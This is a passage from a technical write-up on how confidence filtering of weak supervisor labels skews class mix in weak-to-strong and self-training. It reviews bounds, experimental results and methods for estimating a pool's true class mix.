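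The class mix matters again when the student can't tell apart kinds of items that the filter keeps at different rates. Suppose a pool has 1,000 items of a kind that is 95% yes and 1,000 of a kind that is 10% yes, and the student can't distinguish them. A student trained on the whole pool gives every item a 52.5% probability of yes. If the filter keeps all of the first kind and 200 of the second, the student gives every item 80.8%. The share of yes labels within each kind hasn't changed, but the effect on the student is the same as if the filter had added yes labels. A strong student can usually tell apart more kinds of items than its supervisor can, so this should matter less in weak-to-strong training than when a model trains on its own labels. It may still matter if developers train only the student's last layer.

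The student's lean toward yes also depends on how long it trains. The easiest thing to learn from the retained set is its class mix. A model that gives every item a 78.6% probability of yes, regardless of its content, has a cross-entropy loss of 0.52, about a quarter less than the 0.69 of a model that always gives 50%. With more training, the student relies more on the items themselves, and a constant lean toward yes helps it less.

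However, developers have a good reason to stop early. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained students to pick the more harmless of two replies, using labels from a smaller model. With more passes through the data, the students agreed more closely with their supervisor and became less accurate. The largest GPT-2 model ended up less accurate than the smallest, which had supervised it with 90.95% accuracy. So short training limits how many of the supervisor's mistakes the student copies, but the student's answers may reflect more of the class mix. This trade-off is an inference, because the study did not vary the class mix.

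Hard labels make the student's boundary less certain. A confidence threshold of 0.9 keeps yes labels with log-odds above 2.2 and no labels with log-odds below −2.2. A student that had access to the supervisor's log-odds but trained on hard labels could put its boundary anywhere between those values and still match every retained label. With a boundary at −1, it would answer yes to some items that the supervisor gives up to a 73% probability of being no.

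Where the boundary lands depends on the training method. Zadrozny points out that a support vector machine with a hard margin, which must classify every training item correctly, places the boundary by the items nearest to it, so the number of items elsewhere doesn't matter. The version that tolerates errors sums them over all items, so the denser region has more influence. Neural-network training also averages its loss over all items, so 3,300 yes labels should move the boundary more than 900 no labels do, at least until the student fits them all. Soft labels reduce this effect because the difference between a label of 0.92 and one of 0.99 shows how fast the evidence weakens, which the student can use to extrapolate into the gap.

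*When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (Kurbucz, 2026) derives exactly how much error hard labels cause in a different task, where a researcher estimates how an outcome differs between two groups using only a classifier's probability that each person belongs to one of them. Turning the probabilities into hard labels multiplies the estimated difference by a factor that the researcher can compute without true labels. The factor was below 1 in every case Kurbucz examined, so the estimate was too small. Using the probabilities directly avoids this error if they are calibrated. The result covers the estimated difference, not a student's accuracy, so it supports soft labels only by analogy.

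The worst case for the student is when filtering removes every item of one kind from a class. Suppose the task is to judge whether a passage supports a claim. The correct label is "no" if the passage contradicts the claim or never mentions it. If the supervisor is confident only about contradictions, filtering removes all the unmentioned claims, and upweighting the remaining "no" labels can't replace them. The student may still label such claims correctly from what it learned in pretraining, but nothing in the retained set trains it to.

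### A bound that depends on the rarer class

*Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag, 2022) proves a result that combines the benefit of cleaner labels and the harm from a scarce class in one expression. The setting has two classes and a labeller that may abstain, just as a fixed-threshold filter makes the supervisor abstain. The result, Theorem 1, rests on strong assumptions.

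- Each example has two views, and the labeller uses one while the student uses the other. Their example is a radiology note and the X-ray it describes.
- The two views are independent given the true class. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the note contains no further information about the X-ray.
- The student minimizes its balanced error on the weak labels. Balanced error is the average of the two per-class error rates, or 1 minus balanced accuracy.

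Let α be the share of yes labels that are wrong and γ the share of no labels that are wrong, with α + γ below 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the student's balanced error exceeds that of the best model of its type by at most

C × 1/(1 − α − γ) × √[(V + log(1/δ)) / (n × r_min)]

Here n is the number of labeled examples and r_min is the share of them with the rarer label. V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the student's type of model is, and C stands for constants and logarithmic terms.

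The factor 1/(1 − α − γ) measures how much wrong labels blur the classes. Under the independence assumption, one point of excess balanced error measured against the weak labels corresponds to 1/(1 − α − γ) points measured against the true answers. The product n × r_min is just the number of labels in the rarer class. Leaving out the terms that are the same with and without the filter, the example gives:

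| | All weak labels | Retained at τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong yes labels, α | 22.4% | 10.0% |
| Wrong no labels, γ | 16.2% | 5.0% |
| 1/(1 − α − γ) | 1.63 | 1.18 |
| Labels in the rarer class | 4,500 | 900 |
| Bound, without shared terms | 0.024 | 0.039 |

Cleaner labels lower the bound by 28%. But the rarer class shrinks by a factor of five, which raises the bound by a factor of √5, or 2.24, so the bound ends up about 60% higher after filtering. Most of that increase comes from the imbalance rather than the smaller number of labels. If the 4,200 retained labels were split evenly between the classes, with the same error rates, the bound would be 0.026. The filter would have to keep about 2,350 "no" labels to match the unfiltered bound of 0.024.

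The numbers 0.024 and 0.039 are upper limits, and the true errors may be far below both. The numbers therefore don't predict that the filtered student will do worse. The formula is also crude because it counts only the rarer class. It ignores the 2,400 yes labels beyond the first 900, although these help the student estimate its error rate on yes items. Averaging the sampling error of the two classes instead gives 0.023 without the filter and 0.030 with it, so the filtered set still looks worse, but only by about 30%.

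The theorem assumes that the supervisor's confidence depends only on the note, and that the note is unrelated to the X-ray once the diagnosis is fixed. The retained X-rays of pneumonia patients are then typical of that class, so the theorem describes pure label shift. These assumptions fit weak-to-strong training poorly, because both models usually receive the same text, and items that are hard for one are often hard for the other.

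Minimizing balanced error also keeps the class mix from moving the student's boundary, so in the theorem a skewed set reduces only precision. The shift in log-odds would also affect a student trained on ordinary cross-entropy, unless the developer cancels it, for instance by subtracting it from the student's scores (logit adjustment).

Lang and colleagues found that selecting a subset of the examples usually helped. They tested seven text data sets labelled by simple rules (for example, "good" indicates a positive review), five ways of combining the rules, and two language models as students. They ranked examples by how well each label agreed with the labels of similar examples and kept the top fraction. Average accuracy rose in 61 of the 70 combinations, with a mean gain of 3.65 points. In one case it rose from 72.0% to 91.1%.

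They used one ranking for all classes, although they note that a separate ranking per class could match a known class mix. Their results are evidence that a filter can help even without control over the mix. However, they measured accuracy on held-out items rather than balanced error, and they used a validation set with true labels to choose the fraction to keep. They could keep everything when that worked best on the validation set, a safeguard that a developer who fixes a threshold in advance doesn't have.

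### Repeated rounds

The skew can compound if the student becomes the next supervisor and relabels the whole pool for another round of filtering and training. For example, if the filter keeps accepting 60% of yes labels and 20% of no labels, and each student labels the pool with the same class mix as its training set, the odds of yes in the training set triple every round.

| Round | Pool labelled yes | Pool labelled no | Retained yes | Retained no | Retained odds | Best possible accuracy of the pool labels |
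|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,500 | 4,500 | 3,300 | 900 | 3.7 | 95.0% |
| 2 | 7,857 | 2,143 | 4,714 | 429 | 11 | 71.4% |
| 3 | 9,167 | 833 | 5,500 | 167 | 33 | 58.3% |

The odds of yes rise from 1.2 in the supervisor's labels to 3.7 in the first retained set, then to 11 and 33 in the next two. The last column gives the highest accuracy the labels could have, which assumes that every no label is right. By the second round, this limit is below the original supervisor's accuracy of 80.4%. Meanwhile, the retained set grows from 4,200 labels to 5,143 and then 5,667, so a developer who watched only the number of confident labels would think training was going well.

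This is close to a worst case, since a student that bases its labels on the items themselves won't reproduce the whole skew. If only half of the retained set's log-odds carry over into the student's labels for the pool, the retained odds rise more slowly, from 3.7 to 5.7 to 7.2, and level off at 9. If nothing carries over and the student labels the pool evenly, the retained odds stay at 3.

The acceptance rates also change from one student to the next. A student that leans toward yes becomes surer of its yes labels and less sure of its no labels, which widens the ratio beyond 3 to 1. If training makes the student very confident about everything, both rates approach 100%. The filter then stops adding to the skew but also stops removing errors, and the next student trains on the mix of labels the last one produced.

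Evidence about such loops comes mainly from self-training, in which a model trains on its own confident labels. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that first learns from a small set of true labels, then labels the rest of the data and adds its confident labels to the training set. The model repeats these steps until no unlabelled items remain or none pass the confidence threshold. The paper warns that a very high threshold puts too much trust in the model's confidence, which may be biased because the set of true labels is small.

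Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, found that a training loop can produce skewed labels from the start, even when the data are balanced. They studied FixMatch, a method that keeps labels above a confidence threshold and updates them throughout training. They gave it four labelled photographs from each of ten classes and a balanced set of unlabelled ones. The model's labels were strongly imbalanced early in training and remained so. For instance, it often labelled ships as planes. They conclude that a model can rarely correct such confusions on its own once it trains on them.

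CLIP, a model that matches images to text, also produced imbalanced labels on a balanced collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It assigned more than 3,500 images to one class, about three times the true number. Raising the confidence threshold could make the imbalance worse.

*The Rich Get Richer* (Zhu, Luo and Liu, 2021) measures each class's benefit ratio, which is the gain in its accuracy from adding unlabelled data, divided by the gain from having true labels for all of that data. The ratio is like the performance gap recovered, but uses the model's own starting accuracy in place of the supervisor's. Classes that started out more accurate generally had higher benefit ratios, on both image and text tasks, even when the labelled and unlabelled data were both balanced across classes. On a ten-class photograph dataset, accuracy on "automobile" started high and kept improving, while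 accuracy on "dog" started low and stayed low, and got worse when some classes had fewer labelled images.

Their explanation is that a class gains from extra examples and loses from wrong labels. In a simplified version with two rounds of training, they approximate the benefit ratio as 1 − η/Δ, where η is the error rate of the starting model's labels and Δ is how much the extra examples would reduce error if they were labeled correctly. When η is larger than Δ, the ratio is negative and the class ends up worse off.

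Zhu and colleagues trained models to detect toxic comments and compared eight groups, defined by the race a comment mentioned and whether it was toxic. With 400 labelled comments, three groups had negative benefit ratios when the comments were in their natural proportions, two when the labelled comments were balanced, and one when the unlabelled comments were balanced as well. With 800 labelled comments and both sets balanced, no group had a negative ratio. These experiments used several ways of training on a model's own labels and did not isolate the effect of a confidence threshold. They show that weaker classes can fall further behind, but not how much of the gap a changing class mix explains.

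*The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2022) analyses repeated rounds of self-training mathematically for a simple classifier and two overlapping clouds of points. Many rounds of small updates with soft labels could gradually improve the classifier's boundary. With imbalanced classes, self-training did worse than training on true labels, although two adjustments nearly closed the gap. In the experiments of *Leveraging Ensemble Diversity for Robust Self-Training* (2023), self-training was much less accurate when the initial labelled sample was biased, and on some data sets it did worse than training without the unlabelled data.

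In more recent work, the skew is a known hazard. In *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026), a model trained on 3,467 labelled tweets added its own confident labels over several rounds. After one round, its average confidence was 0.94 for a majority class and 0.87 for another, even though the researchers gave rarer classes more weight in training. A threshold of 0.9 would probably have accepted labels for the majority class much more often. *Fairness Without Labels* (2025), which classifies faces by gender, keeps equal numbers of male and female labels in each round to avoid reinforcing a bias toward the majority. *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) applies the same idea to the pixels of a single image, where the model updates its labels after every step and the more common of the two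 classes can otherwise dominate.

A self-training model usually keeps its original true labels in the training set, which limits drift. A strong student in weak-to-strong training has no true labels, but it is more capable than its supervisor, so its new labels may undo some of the skew. Before starting a second round, a developer can check whether the student has learned the skew by having it label the whole pool without a filter. In the example, yes odds close to 3.7 would mean that the student has learned the class mix of the retained labels, while odds near 1 would mean that it mostly has not. This check requires no true labels, but the developer needs some idea of the pool's real class mix to interpret it.

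## What weak-to-strong experiments show

To test these predictions directly, researchers would train a strong student with and without a confidence filter and report each class's share of the labels before and after filtering. None of the weak-to-strong experiments described here reports those shares, but they do show when filtering helps the student and how it changes other aspects of the data, such as the difficulty of the questions.

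### The most confident labels from each class

Burns and colleagues trained students on only the 5–20% of weak labels in each class that the supervisor was most confident in. This helped when the weak labels were very poor, at about 60% accuracy, but not once accuracy reached 70–80%. They saw this pattern on both language tasks and chess puzzles, though they report no scores for individual runs and describe the experiments as preliminary.

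Keeping the same fraction of each class leaves the class mix of the weak labels unchanged. In the 10,000-item example, keeping 20% of each class would retain 1,100 yes labels and 900 no labels, so the retained set would be 55% yes, like the weak labels, instead of 78.6%. It is unclear how this rule worked for chess, where a label is a move and there is no fixed list of classes.

The benchmark also balanced the classes before filtering and in the test sets, where random guessing scores 50%. A student that leaned toward one class would have lost accuracy there. The experiment therefore measures the effect of dropping doubtful labels while the class mix stays almost constant, and is not evidence that a single threshold for all classes is harmless.

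The turning point at 70–80% fits the bound from *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*. If both classes have the same error rate, the bound's factor for wrong labels is 5 at 60% accuracy, 2.5 at 70% and 1.7 at 80%. A filter that removed every error would reduce this factor to 1, but keeping only 20% of each class multiplies the rest of the bound by √5, or about 2.2. The filter can therefore improve the bound at 60% accuracy but not at 80%, even if it removes every error. The match may be partly coincidence, since the bound relies on strong assumptions.

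The soft labels on the language tasks may also have left filtering with less to fix.

### Easy examples with correct labels

Confidence filtering removes label errors, but it also makes the training set smaller and easier. Burns and colleagues isolated the effect of easier data by training models on easy examples with true labels.

The chess experiments used the difficulty ratings that a puzzle website calculates from people's attempts. They trained models on 50,000 puzzles rated below a cut-off that varied from 800 to 1,300, though the 800 cut-off left only 25,000 puzzles, and tested them on puzzles rated above 2,000. The models did well on the test set as a whole, but on the hard puzzles they did no better than the same models without training on puzzles, and sometimes slightly worse.

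For the language tasks, an example's difficulty was the size of the smallest model that reliably got it right. Models were then trained on examples up to a given difficulty, always with the same number of examples. Accuracy generally rose as the training set included harder examples, although small models got worse once the examples were too hard for them. Since the labels were all correct and the number of examples was fixed, the difference came from the makeup of the training set.

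How much training on easy examples limits generalization may depend on how difficulty is measured. In a preliminary test, Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 judge which of two questions was easier and trained models on the easiest 30% or 50%. The models generalized to harder questions better than in the main experiments, though noise in GPT-4's ratings could explain this. GPT-4's ratings, human ratings and the weak model's confidence agreed fairly well on reasoning tasks such as mathematics, but much less on some language tasks. So on reasoning tasks, filtering by confidence is probably similar to filtering by difficulty.

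Selecting the same fraction of each class doesn't prevent skew within a class. For one of the 22 data sets, Burns and colleagues merged the "contradicts" and "neither" answers of an entailment task into one class, so a filter could keep the right number of labels in the merged class and still keep mostly contradictions.

They did find one sign of trouble with unbalanced classes. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for moving its probabilities away from 50% helped in early tests that trained only a final layer, but it gave negative results when the training data were highly imbalanced. They give no figures or explanation. One possible reason is that the term turns a student's slight lean toward the common class into confident answers.

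### One cut-off for every question

Guo and Yang used a filter that could change the class mix, because their median-entropy cut-off applied to every question regardless of its answer.

Guo and Yang trained students on four data sets: HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible ending to a sentence), MMLU (the exam questions described earlier), ETHICS-commonsense (judging whether an action was acceptable) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems). The students trained on every reordered or reworded version of each retained question, which made the filtered set larger than the original. For a fairer comparison, Guo and Yang also trained students on a random sample of the filtered set that was the same size as the original.

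The table gives accuracies in per cent for two students, both supervised by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Student and data set | Supervisor | Student, all weak labels | Student, filtered, same size | Student, filtered, all versions | Student, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, HellaSwag | 80.1 | 81.2 | 80.0 | 82.7 | 85.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 40.4 | 44.4 | 44.6 | 50.0 | 50.9 |
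| Llama 2 13B, ETHICS | 79.0 | 67.2 | 81.3 | 76.5 | 84.2 |
| Llama 2 13B, GSM8K | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Mistral 7B, HellaSwag | 80.1 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 86.1 | 90.2 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 40.4 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 45.8 | 59.4 |
| Mistral 7B, ETHICS | 79.0 | 73.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 | 89.8 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 5.8 | 5.9 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 12.6 |

Filtering did worse than using all the weak labels in two cases. On HellaSwag, the Llama 2 13B student lost 1.2 points with the same-size set and ended up slightly below its supervisor. On MMLU, the Mistral student lost 5.1 points with the full filtered set, although the same-size set made no difference. Two other model pairs did not lose accuracy from filtering. Across the 16 combinations of model pair and data set, each version of the filter raised accuracy in 14, lowered it in one and left it unchanged to three decimal places in one.

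The filter probably didn't skew the mix of option letters. If the supervisor gives the same answer for every ordering of the options, that answer appears under different letters, and the student trains on all those versions. Each letter should therefore be the label about equally often in the retained set, whatever the supervisor's preference.

ETHICS is different because reordering doesn't expose a preference for a word such as "acceptable". A single cut-off could easily keep more of one verdict than the other. Yet in all four model pairs, the same-size filtered set produced its largest gain on ETHICS, between 8 and 20 points. Students trained on all the weak labels did worse than their supervisors there, so part of the gain was a recovery from unusually poor training. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the filter left the verdicts fairly balanced or the cleaner labels outweighed the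 skew.

Guo and Yang also tried keeping every answer and giving the less reliable ones less weight. An answer's weight depends on its share of the repeated answers, and is 1 when they all agree. In their example, where 5% and 10% each appear twice and 2% appears once, the weights are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. With all versions included, students trained this way beat students trained on the original weak labels in 14 of the 16 combinations.

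Weighting can skew the class mix just as filtering can. The formula for the retained share still holds if a_k is the average weight of class k's labels instead of the fraction that passed. Guo and Yang's only class-level result is a plot of the average weight for each pairing of weak label and true answer. The average weight is highest where the two match. Without the number of labels in each pairing, the plot isn't enough to calculate the class mix of either the weighted or the filtered set.

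### Harder questions and rarer subjects

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* comes closest to measuring a changed mix in weak-to-strong training. It recorded a fall in difficulty and in probability problems on competition mathematics. It also measured what happened to the student in two model pairs, with Llama 3 8B supervising Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek 7B supervising DeepSeek 67B.

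Filtering the weak labels substantially improved both students. On GSM8K, the Llama student scored 75.20% with all the weak labels and 80.28% with the filtered ones, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) rose from 0.07 to 0.99. The DeepSeek student rose from 62.39% to 71.11%, and its PGR from 0.51 to 0.83. On the competition problems, the PGR rose from 0.36 to 1.13 for Llama and from 0.66 to 1.20 for DeepSeek, which means that with filtering, both students beat the copies trained on true labels.

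Raising the threshold kept making the labels more accurate, but beyond some point the student got worse. The researchers attribute this to the loss of hard questions and rare subjects. A higher threshold also leaves fewer questions, so part of the decline may come from having less data. Burns and colleagues' experiments with easy examples make the researchers' explanation more plausible, because the number of examples stayed the same in those experiments.

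The researchers then tried to recover the questions the filter had dropped. They had the newly trained student answer each one several times and added those on which its answers agreed to the filtered set. Then they trained a fresh copy of the strong model on the combined set, whose mix of difficulty and subjects was close to the original.

On GSM8K, this second stage raised accuracy from 80.28% to 81.50% for Llama and from 71.11% to 72.94% for DeepSeek. The gains on the competition problems were under one percentage point. The second stage added much less than the filter had on GSM8K. Because the second stage also added data, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from restoring the mix.

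### Groups within classes

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied a different kind of imbalance. A spurious correlation is a link in the training data between the correct label and a feature that doesn't determine it. For example, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, and most photographs of landbirds have land. The photographs of both birds that break this pattern form a minority group. A model that relies on the background does well on the majority and badly on the minority.

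Their theory has two minority shares. η_sup is the minority's share of the labelled data that trained the supervisor, and η_pool is its share of the pool that the supervisor labels and the student trains on. A third share, η_test, is the minority's share of the data on which they evaluate both models.

The theory covers regression, in which a model predicts a number. The correct number depends in the same way for both groups on an item's "core" features (the bird, in the example). Both models could represent this relationship exactly, so the supervisor makes errors only because it learned from a limited number of noisy examples. The student's advantage is that its internal representation mixes less group information, such as the background, with the core features.

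The result is simplest when the two models represent the group information in unrelated ways and the pool is very large. Leaving out a factor that both share, the expected errors are:

supervisor: p + (η_test − η_sup)² × D

student: 1 + (η_pool − η_sup)² × D

Here p is at least 2 and grows with the amount of group information in the supervisor's representation. D measures how far apart the two groups are in that representation, relative to the spread within each group. The student's error grows with the squared difference between the two minority shares. The student's gain over the supervisor therefore shrinks as that difference grows, and can become negative.

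The supervisor's errors vary with the group feature. The student can't represent that variation, so it learns the average error over the pool. That average is smallest when the pool has the same group mix as the supervisor's training data, because a regression is most precise near the mean of its training data.

The table works through four cases with p = 2, D = 10 and a test set in which the minority makes up half.

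| η_sup | η_pool | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

If the supervisor learned from data with few minority items, a balanced pool makes the student worse. In an example from Liu and colleagues with η_sup = 0.4 and η_pool = 0.1, the student does worse than its supervisor whenever D is above 12.5 × (p − 1), however large the pool. If the two models represent the groups in similar ways, the best pool mix can differ from the mix in the supervisor's training data.

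The experiments tested the theory on four image data sets, using five pretrained image models in up to ten supervisor–student pairs. Training changed only each model's final classification layer. In one set of runs, the supervisor had learned from balanced groups, and the minority's share of the pool increased from zero. In the other, the supervisor had learned from the original skewed data, and the minority's share increased from its original level to 50%. The theory predicts that as this share increases, the gain will rise with the balanced supervisor and fall with the skewed one.

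| Data set | Misleading feature | Original minority share | Balanced supervisor: pairs whose gain rose | Skewed supervisor: pairs whose gain fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background, for the type of bird | 5% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | Gender, for the age of a face | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | Indoor or outdoor scene, for cat or dog | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | Background, for nine kinds of object | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

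Most pairs moved in the predicted direction, even though these are classification tasks and the theory is about regression.

### Retraining on the student's confident examples

Liu and colleagues then proposed a remedy that needs no group labels. After the student trains on all the weak labels, they select the examples on which its own predictions have the lowest entropy. They retrain the student on the weak labels of those examples with generalized cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the student gives to the weak label. When q is above 0, weak labels with very low p influence training less than they would under standard cross-entropy.

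Retraining beat ordinary weak-to-strong training in 67 of 70 combinations of data set, setting and model pair. It raised average accuracy over ordinary training by 7.02% on Waterbirds, 4.32% on BFFHQ, 7.50% on BG-COCO and 11.73% on ImageNet-9. The three exceptions all had a skewed supervisor and a balanced pool.

Two ablations tested which part of the method mattered, one retraining without selecting examples and the other with ordinary cross-entropy. The last two columns of the table give the full method's accuracy gain over each version, in percentage points. ImageNet-9 has no clear worst group.

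| Supervisor and pool | Data set | Relative improvement, average accuracy | Relative improvement, worst group | Points from selection | Points from the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced supervisor, skewed pool | Waterbirds | 6.3% | 10.1% | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| | BFFHQ | 5.5% | 4.1% | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| | BG-COCO | 10.5% | 11.8% | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| | ImageNet-9 | 12.2% | – | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Skewed supervisor, balanced pool | Waterbirds | 7.7% | 32.2% | 4.8 | 1.0 |
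| | BFFHQ | 3.1% | 3.6% | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| | BG-COCO | 4.5% | 3.7% | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| | ImageNet-9 | 11.2% | – | 5.1 | 0.5 |

When the supervisor was trained on imbalanced data and the pool was balanced, almost all of the student's most confident examples came from the majority group. Selecting these examples unbalanced the pool, and the student improved. A possible explanation from the theory is that dropping minority examples moves the pool toward the mix the supervisor learned from. In the worked example, cutting the minority's share of the pool from 50% to 10% would reduce the student's error from 3.0 to 1.0.

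Selection alone raised even the worst group's accuracy, by 8.6 points on Waterbirds, 3.7 on BFFHQ and 5.4 on BG-COCO. This also fits the simple formula, in which the student's error doesn't depend on the test mix, so a better-matched pool helps both groups.

Nearly all of the confident examples also had correct weak labels, so selection removed errors as well as changing the group mix. Retraining without selection doesn't separate these two effects, but training on a random sample with the same group mix would help.

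With a balanced supervisor and a skewed pool, selection added 2.8 to 5.0 points, which suggests that cleaner labels matter too. If selection also favoured the majority there, it moved the pool slightly further from the supervisor's mix, which is harmful according to the theory. Liu and colleagues report the group mix of the selected examples only for the skewed supervisor, so this explanation remains a guess.

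In theory, when the pool is not very large and the models represent the groups differently, the gap between the student's errors on the two groups is proportional to 1 − 2η_pool. A balanced pool (η_pool = 1/2) therefore closes the gap, although the student's average error may be higher.

The gains may be somewhat overstated because Liu and colleagues searched over several settings for the fraction of examples to keep and the value of q, while ordinary training had no such settings to tune. When they needed validation data, they took it from the balanced test data, which a developer without true labels couldn't do. Burns and colleagues tried generalized cross-entropy on their own tasks and found no improvement.

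These results don't carry over directly to classes. Of the four data sets, only Waterbirds has unequal classes in its original version, with about 23% waterbirds. The other three have equal classes even when the minority group has almost disappeared, so counting labels per class wouldn't reveal the skew. In the theory, the correct answer depends on the core features in the same way for both groups, so a student can learn that relationship from the majority alone. But removing most of the "no" items from a yes/no task also changes the student's estimate of how common "no" is.

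Liu and colleagues also select examples by the student's confidence, after it has trained once on the whole pool, rather than by the weak supervisor's. The supervisor may be most confident about different examples, and a developer who filters before training the student has only the supervisor's confidence to use.

### Using the student's own labels

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang and colleagues keep all items. They train the strong model on a separate data set with true labels to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. If the predicted probability that it knows the answer is above 0.8, the strong model trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted toward the labels of similar items.

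With a GPT-2 supervisor, this raised the student's accuracy from 77.9% to 83.3% on science questions, from 65.9% to 68.6% on yes/no reading questions, and from 72.0% to 75.1% on questions about everyday situations. With a stronger supervisor, the gains were about 2.5 points on each set of questions.

Every item stays in the training set, so the mix of items can't change, but the source of the labels may still differ by class. Lang and colleagues balanced their multiple-choice data between right and wrong candidate answers. They list six science questions, each with a candidate answer and the strong model's estimated probability that it knows the answer. The three with high estimates (99.6%) all have the correct answer, such as "cancer" for the disease that results from an unregulated cell cycle. The three with low estimates (about 13%) all have a wrong one, such as "acid snow" for what forms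 when nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolve in rain.

If that pattern held across the data set, the student would label most of the yes items itself and leave most of the no items to the weak supervisor. Six chosen examples can't establish that the pattern holds, but counting the items above and below 0.8 in each class would show whether it does.

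## Which class mix to aim for, and how to estimate it

Every correction for a skewed retained set moves the set, or the student trained on it, toward some class mix, which the developer has to choose. In the 10,000-item example, the pool's true mix is an equal split, so matching the pool and balancing the classes give the same target. Most pools are not balanced, and for them the two targets differ.

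### Four candidate targets

Equal shares suit a student that developers will judge on balanced accuracy, which counts every class the same, or a developer who doesn't know where the student will be used. Lipton and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating a new class mix. The bound grows with the sum of the squared weights q_k/p_k, where p_k is the share of class k in training and q_k its share in use. A student trained on equal shares and used where 90% of items are yes has weights of 1.8 and 0.2, whose squares sum to 3.3. A student trained on 90% yes and used where 90% of items are no has weights of 0.11 and 9, whose squares sum to 81. Lipton and colleagues therefore advise building a balanced training set if the future mix is unknown, and correcting the classifier later. Their advice assumes that the developer can pick items of each class to annotate. With only weak labels,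 the developer can't reliably find more items of a rare class.

The pool's true class mix is the natural target for undoing the filter's effect on class balance. A developer who knows the true shares can match them by ranking each class separately. Lang and colleagues mention this option in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*. This target makes most sense when the pool is representative of the items the student model will be used on.

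The class mix in the training pool often differs from the mix in use. A pool of messages that users have reported might be 30% abusive, while 1% of all messages are. If overall accuracy matters, the mix in use is the right target, because the best answer to a doubtful item depends on how common each class is there. But developers may not know this mix, and it can change, as it did for the pneumonia classifier between August and January.

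The developer usually knows the exact class mix of the supervisor's training data, and the supervisor's probabilities are most likely to be calibrated for that mix. Liu and colleagues found that a student gains less as the pool's minority share moves away from the share in the supervisor's training data, but their result concerns groups within the data, not classes. Researchers often set the supervisor's class mix by hand, as Burns and colleagues did, so it may be unrelated to the pool's mix. For classes, the supervisor's training mix is the weakest of the four candidates.

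The target class mix also differs slightly depending on whether it is set for the true answers or for the labels. If the developer in the example kept all 900 confident no labels and a random 900 of the confident yes labels, half the labels would be yes, but only 47.5% of the true answers would be, because yes labels are wrong more often than no labels. To make half the true answers yes, 52.9% of the labels would need to be yes.

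### Why the weak labels can't reveal the true mix

The supervisor in the example labels 55% of the pool yes. Each of the following pools would produce that figure.

| True yes share | Yes items labelled yes | No items labelled yes | All items labelled yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 92.5% | 30.0% | 55% |
| 50% | 85.4% | 24.6% | 55% |
| 60% | 80.0% | 17.5% | 55% |

The weak supervisor computes both its labels and its confidences from the item alone, so every number the developer can see would be the same if the true labels were different. The developer therefore can't tell from these numbers whether the supervisor is biased toward yes or the data really has a surplus of yes items.

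Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, point out that several assumptions can fit the same observations but call for different corrections. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) mentions latent class models as a method that doesn't need true labels. These models infer the true classes from patterns of agreement among labels. But they need an assumption about how the labels' errors are related, and repeated answers from one supervisor tend to share its biases.

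To get the missing information, the developer can either check some of the pool or use error rates or calibrated probabilities from other data.

### Counting classes in an audited sample

The simplest method is to draw items at random from the pool, find their true labels, and count. If a share π of the pool belongs to a class and the audit covers n items, the standard error of the estimated share is

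√[π(1 − π)/n]

If half the pool is yes and the sample has 400 items, the standard error of the estimated yes share is 0.025, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 5 points either way. Halving the error takes four times as many items. The sample has to come from the whole pool, because an audit of the retained set would put the yes share near 71.8%, and the developer would then aim for the imbalance the filter caused.

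In *Class-Distribution-Aware Pseudo-Labeling for Semi-Supervised Multi-Label Learning*, Xie, Niu and colleagues (2023) set their targets from the class counts in the labelled data, for photographs that can contain several kinds of object. With 5% of one dataset labelled, the class shares in the labelled images almost matched those in the unlabelled images. They also prove that the gap shrinks at roughly the rate 1/√n, where n is the number of labelled images. Both results depend on the labelled and unlabelled images coming from the same source.

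Rare classes need larger audits. If a class makes up 2% of the pool, a random audit of 400 items will contain about 8 examples of it, and the estimated share will have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, about a third of the share. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a similar problem with postings labelled by a language model. The class of interest made up 13% of the postings, and the model missed 55% of that class. A random audit of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses, and the precision of the corrected estimate depends on those few.

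The weak labels can make an audit more precise. The developer samples separately from the items labelled yes and those labelled no, measures how many in each group are truly yes, and weights the results by the size of each group. In the example, 77.6% of the yes labels and 16.2% of the no labels belong to yes items:

0.55 × 0.776 + 0.45 × 0.162 = 0.50

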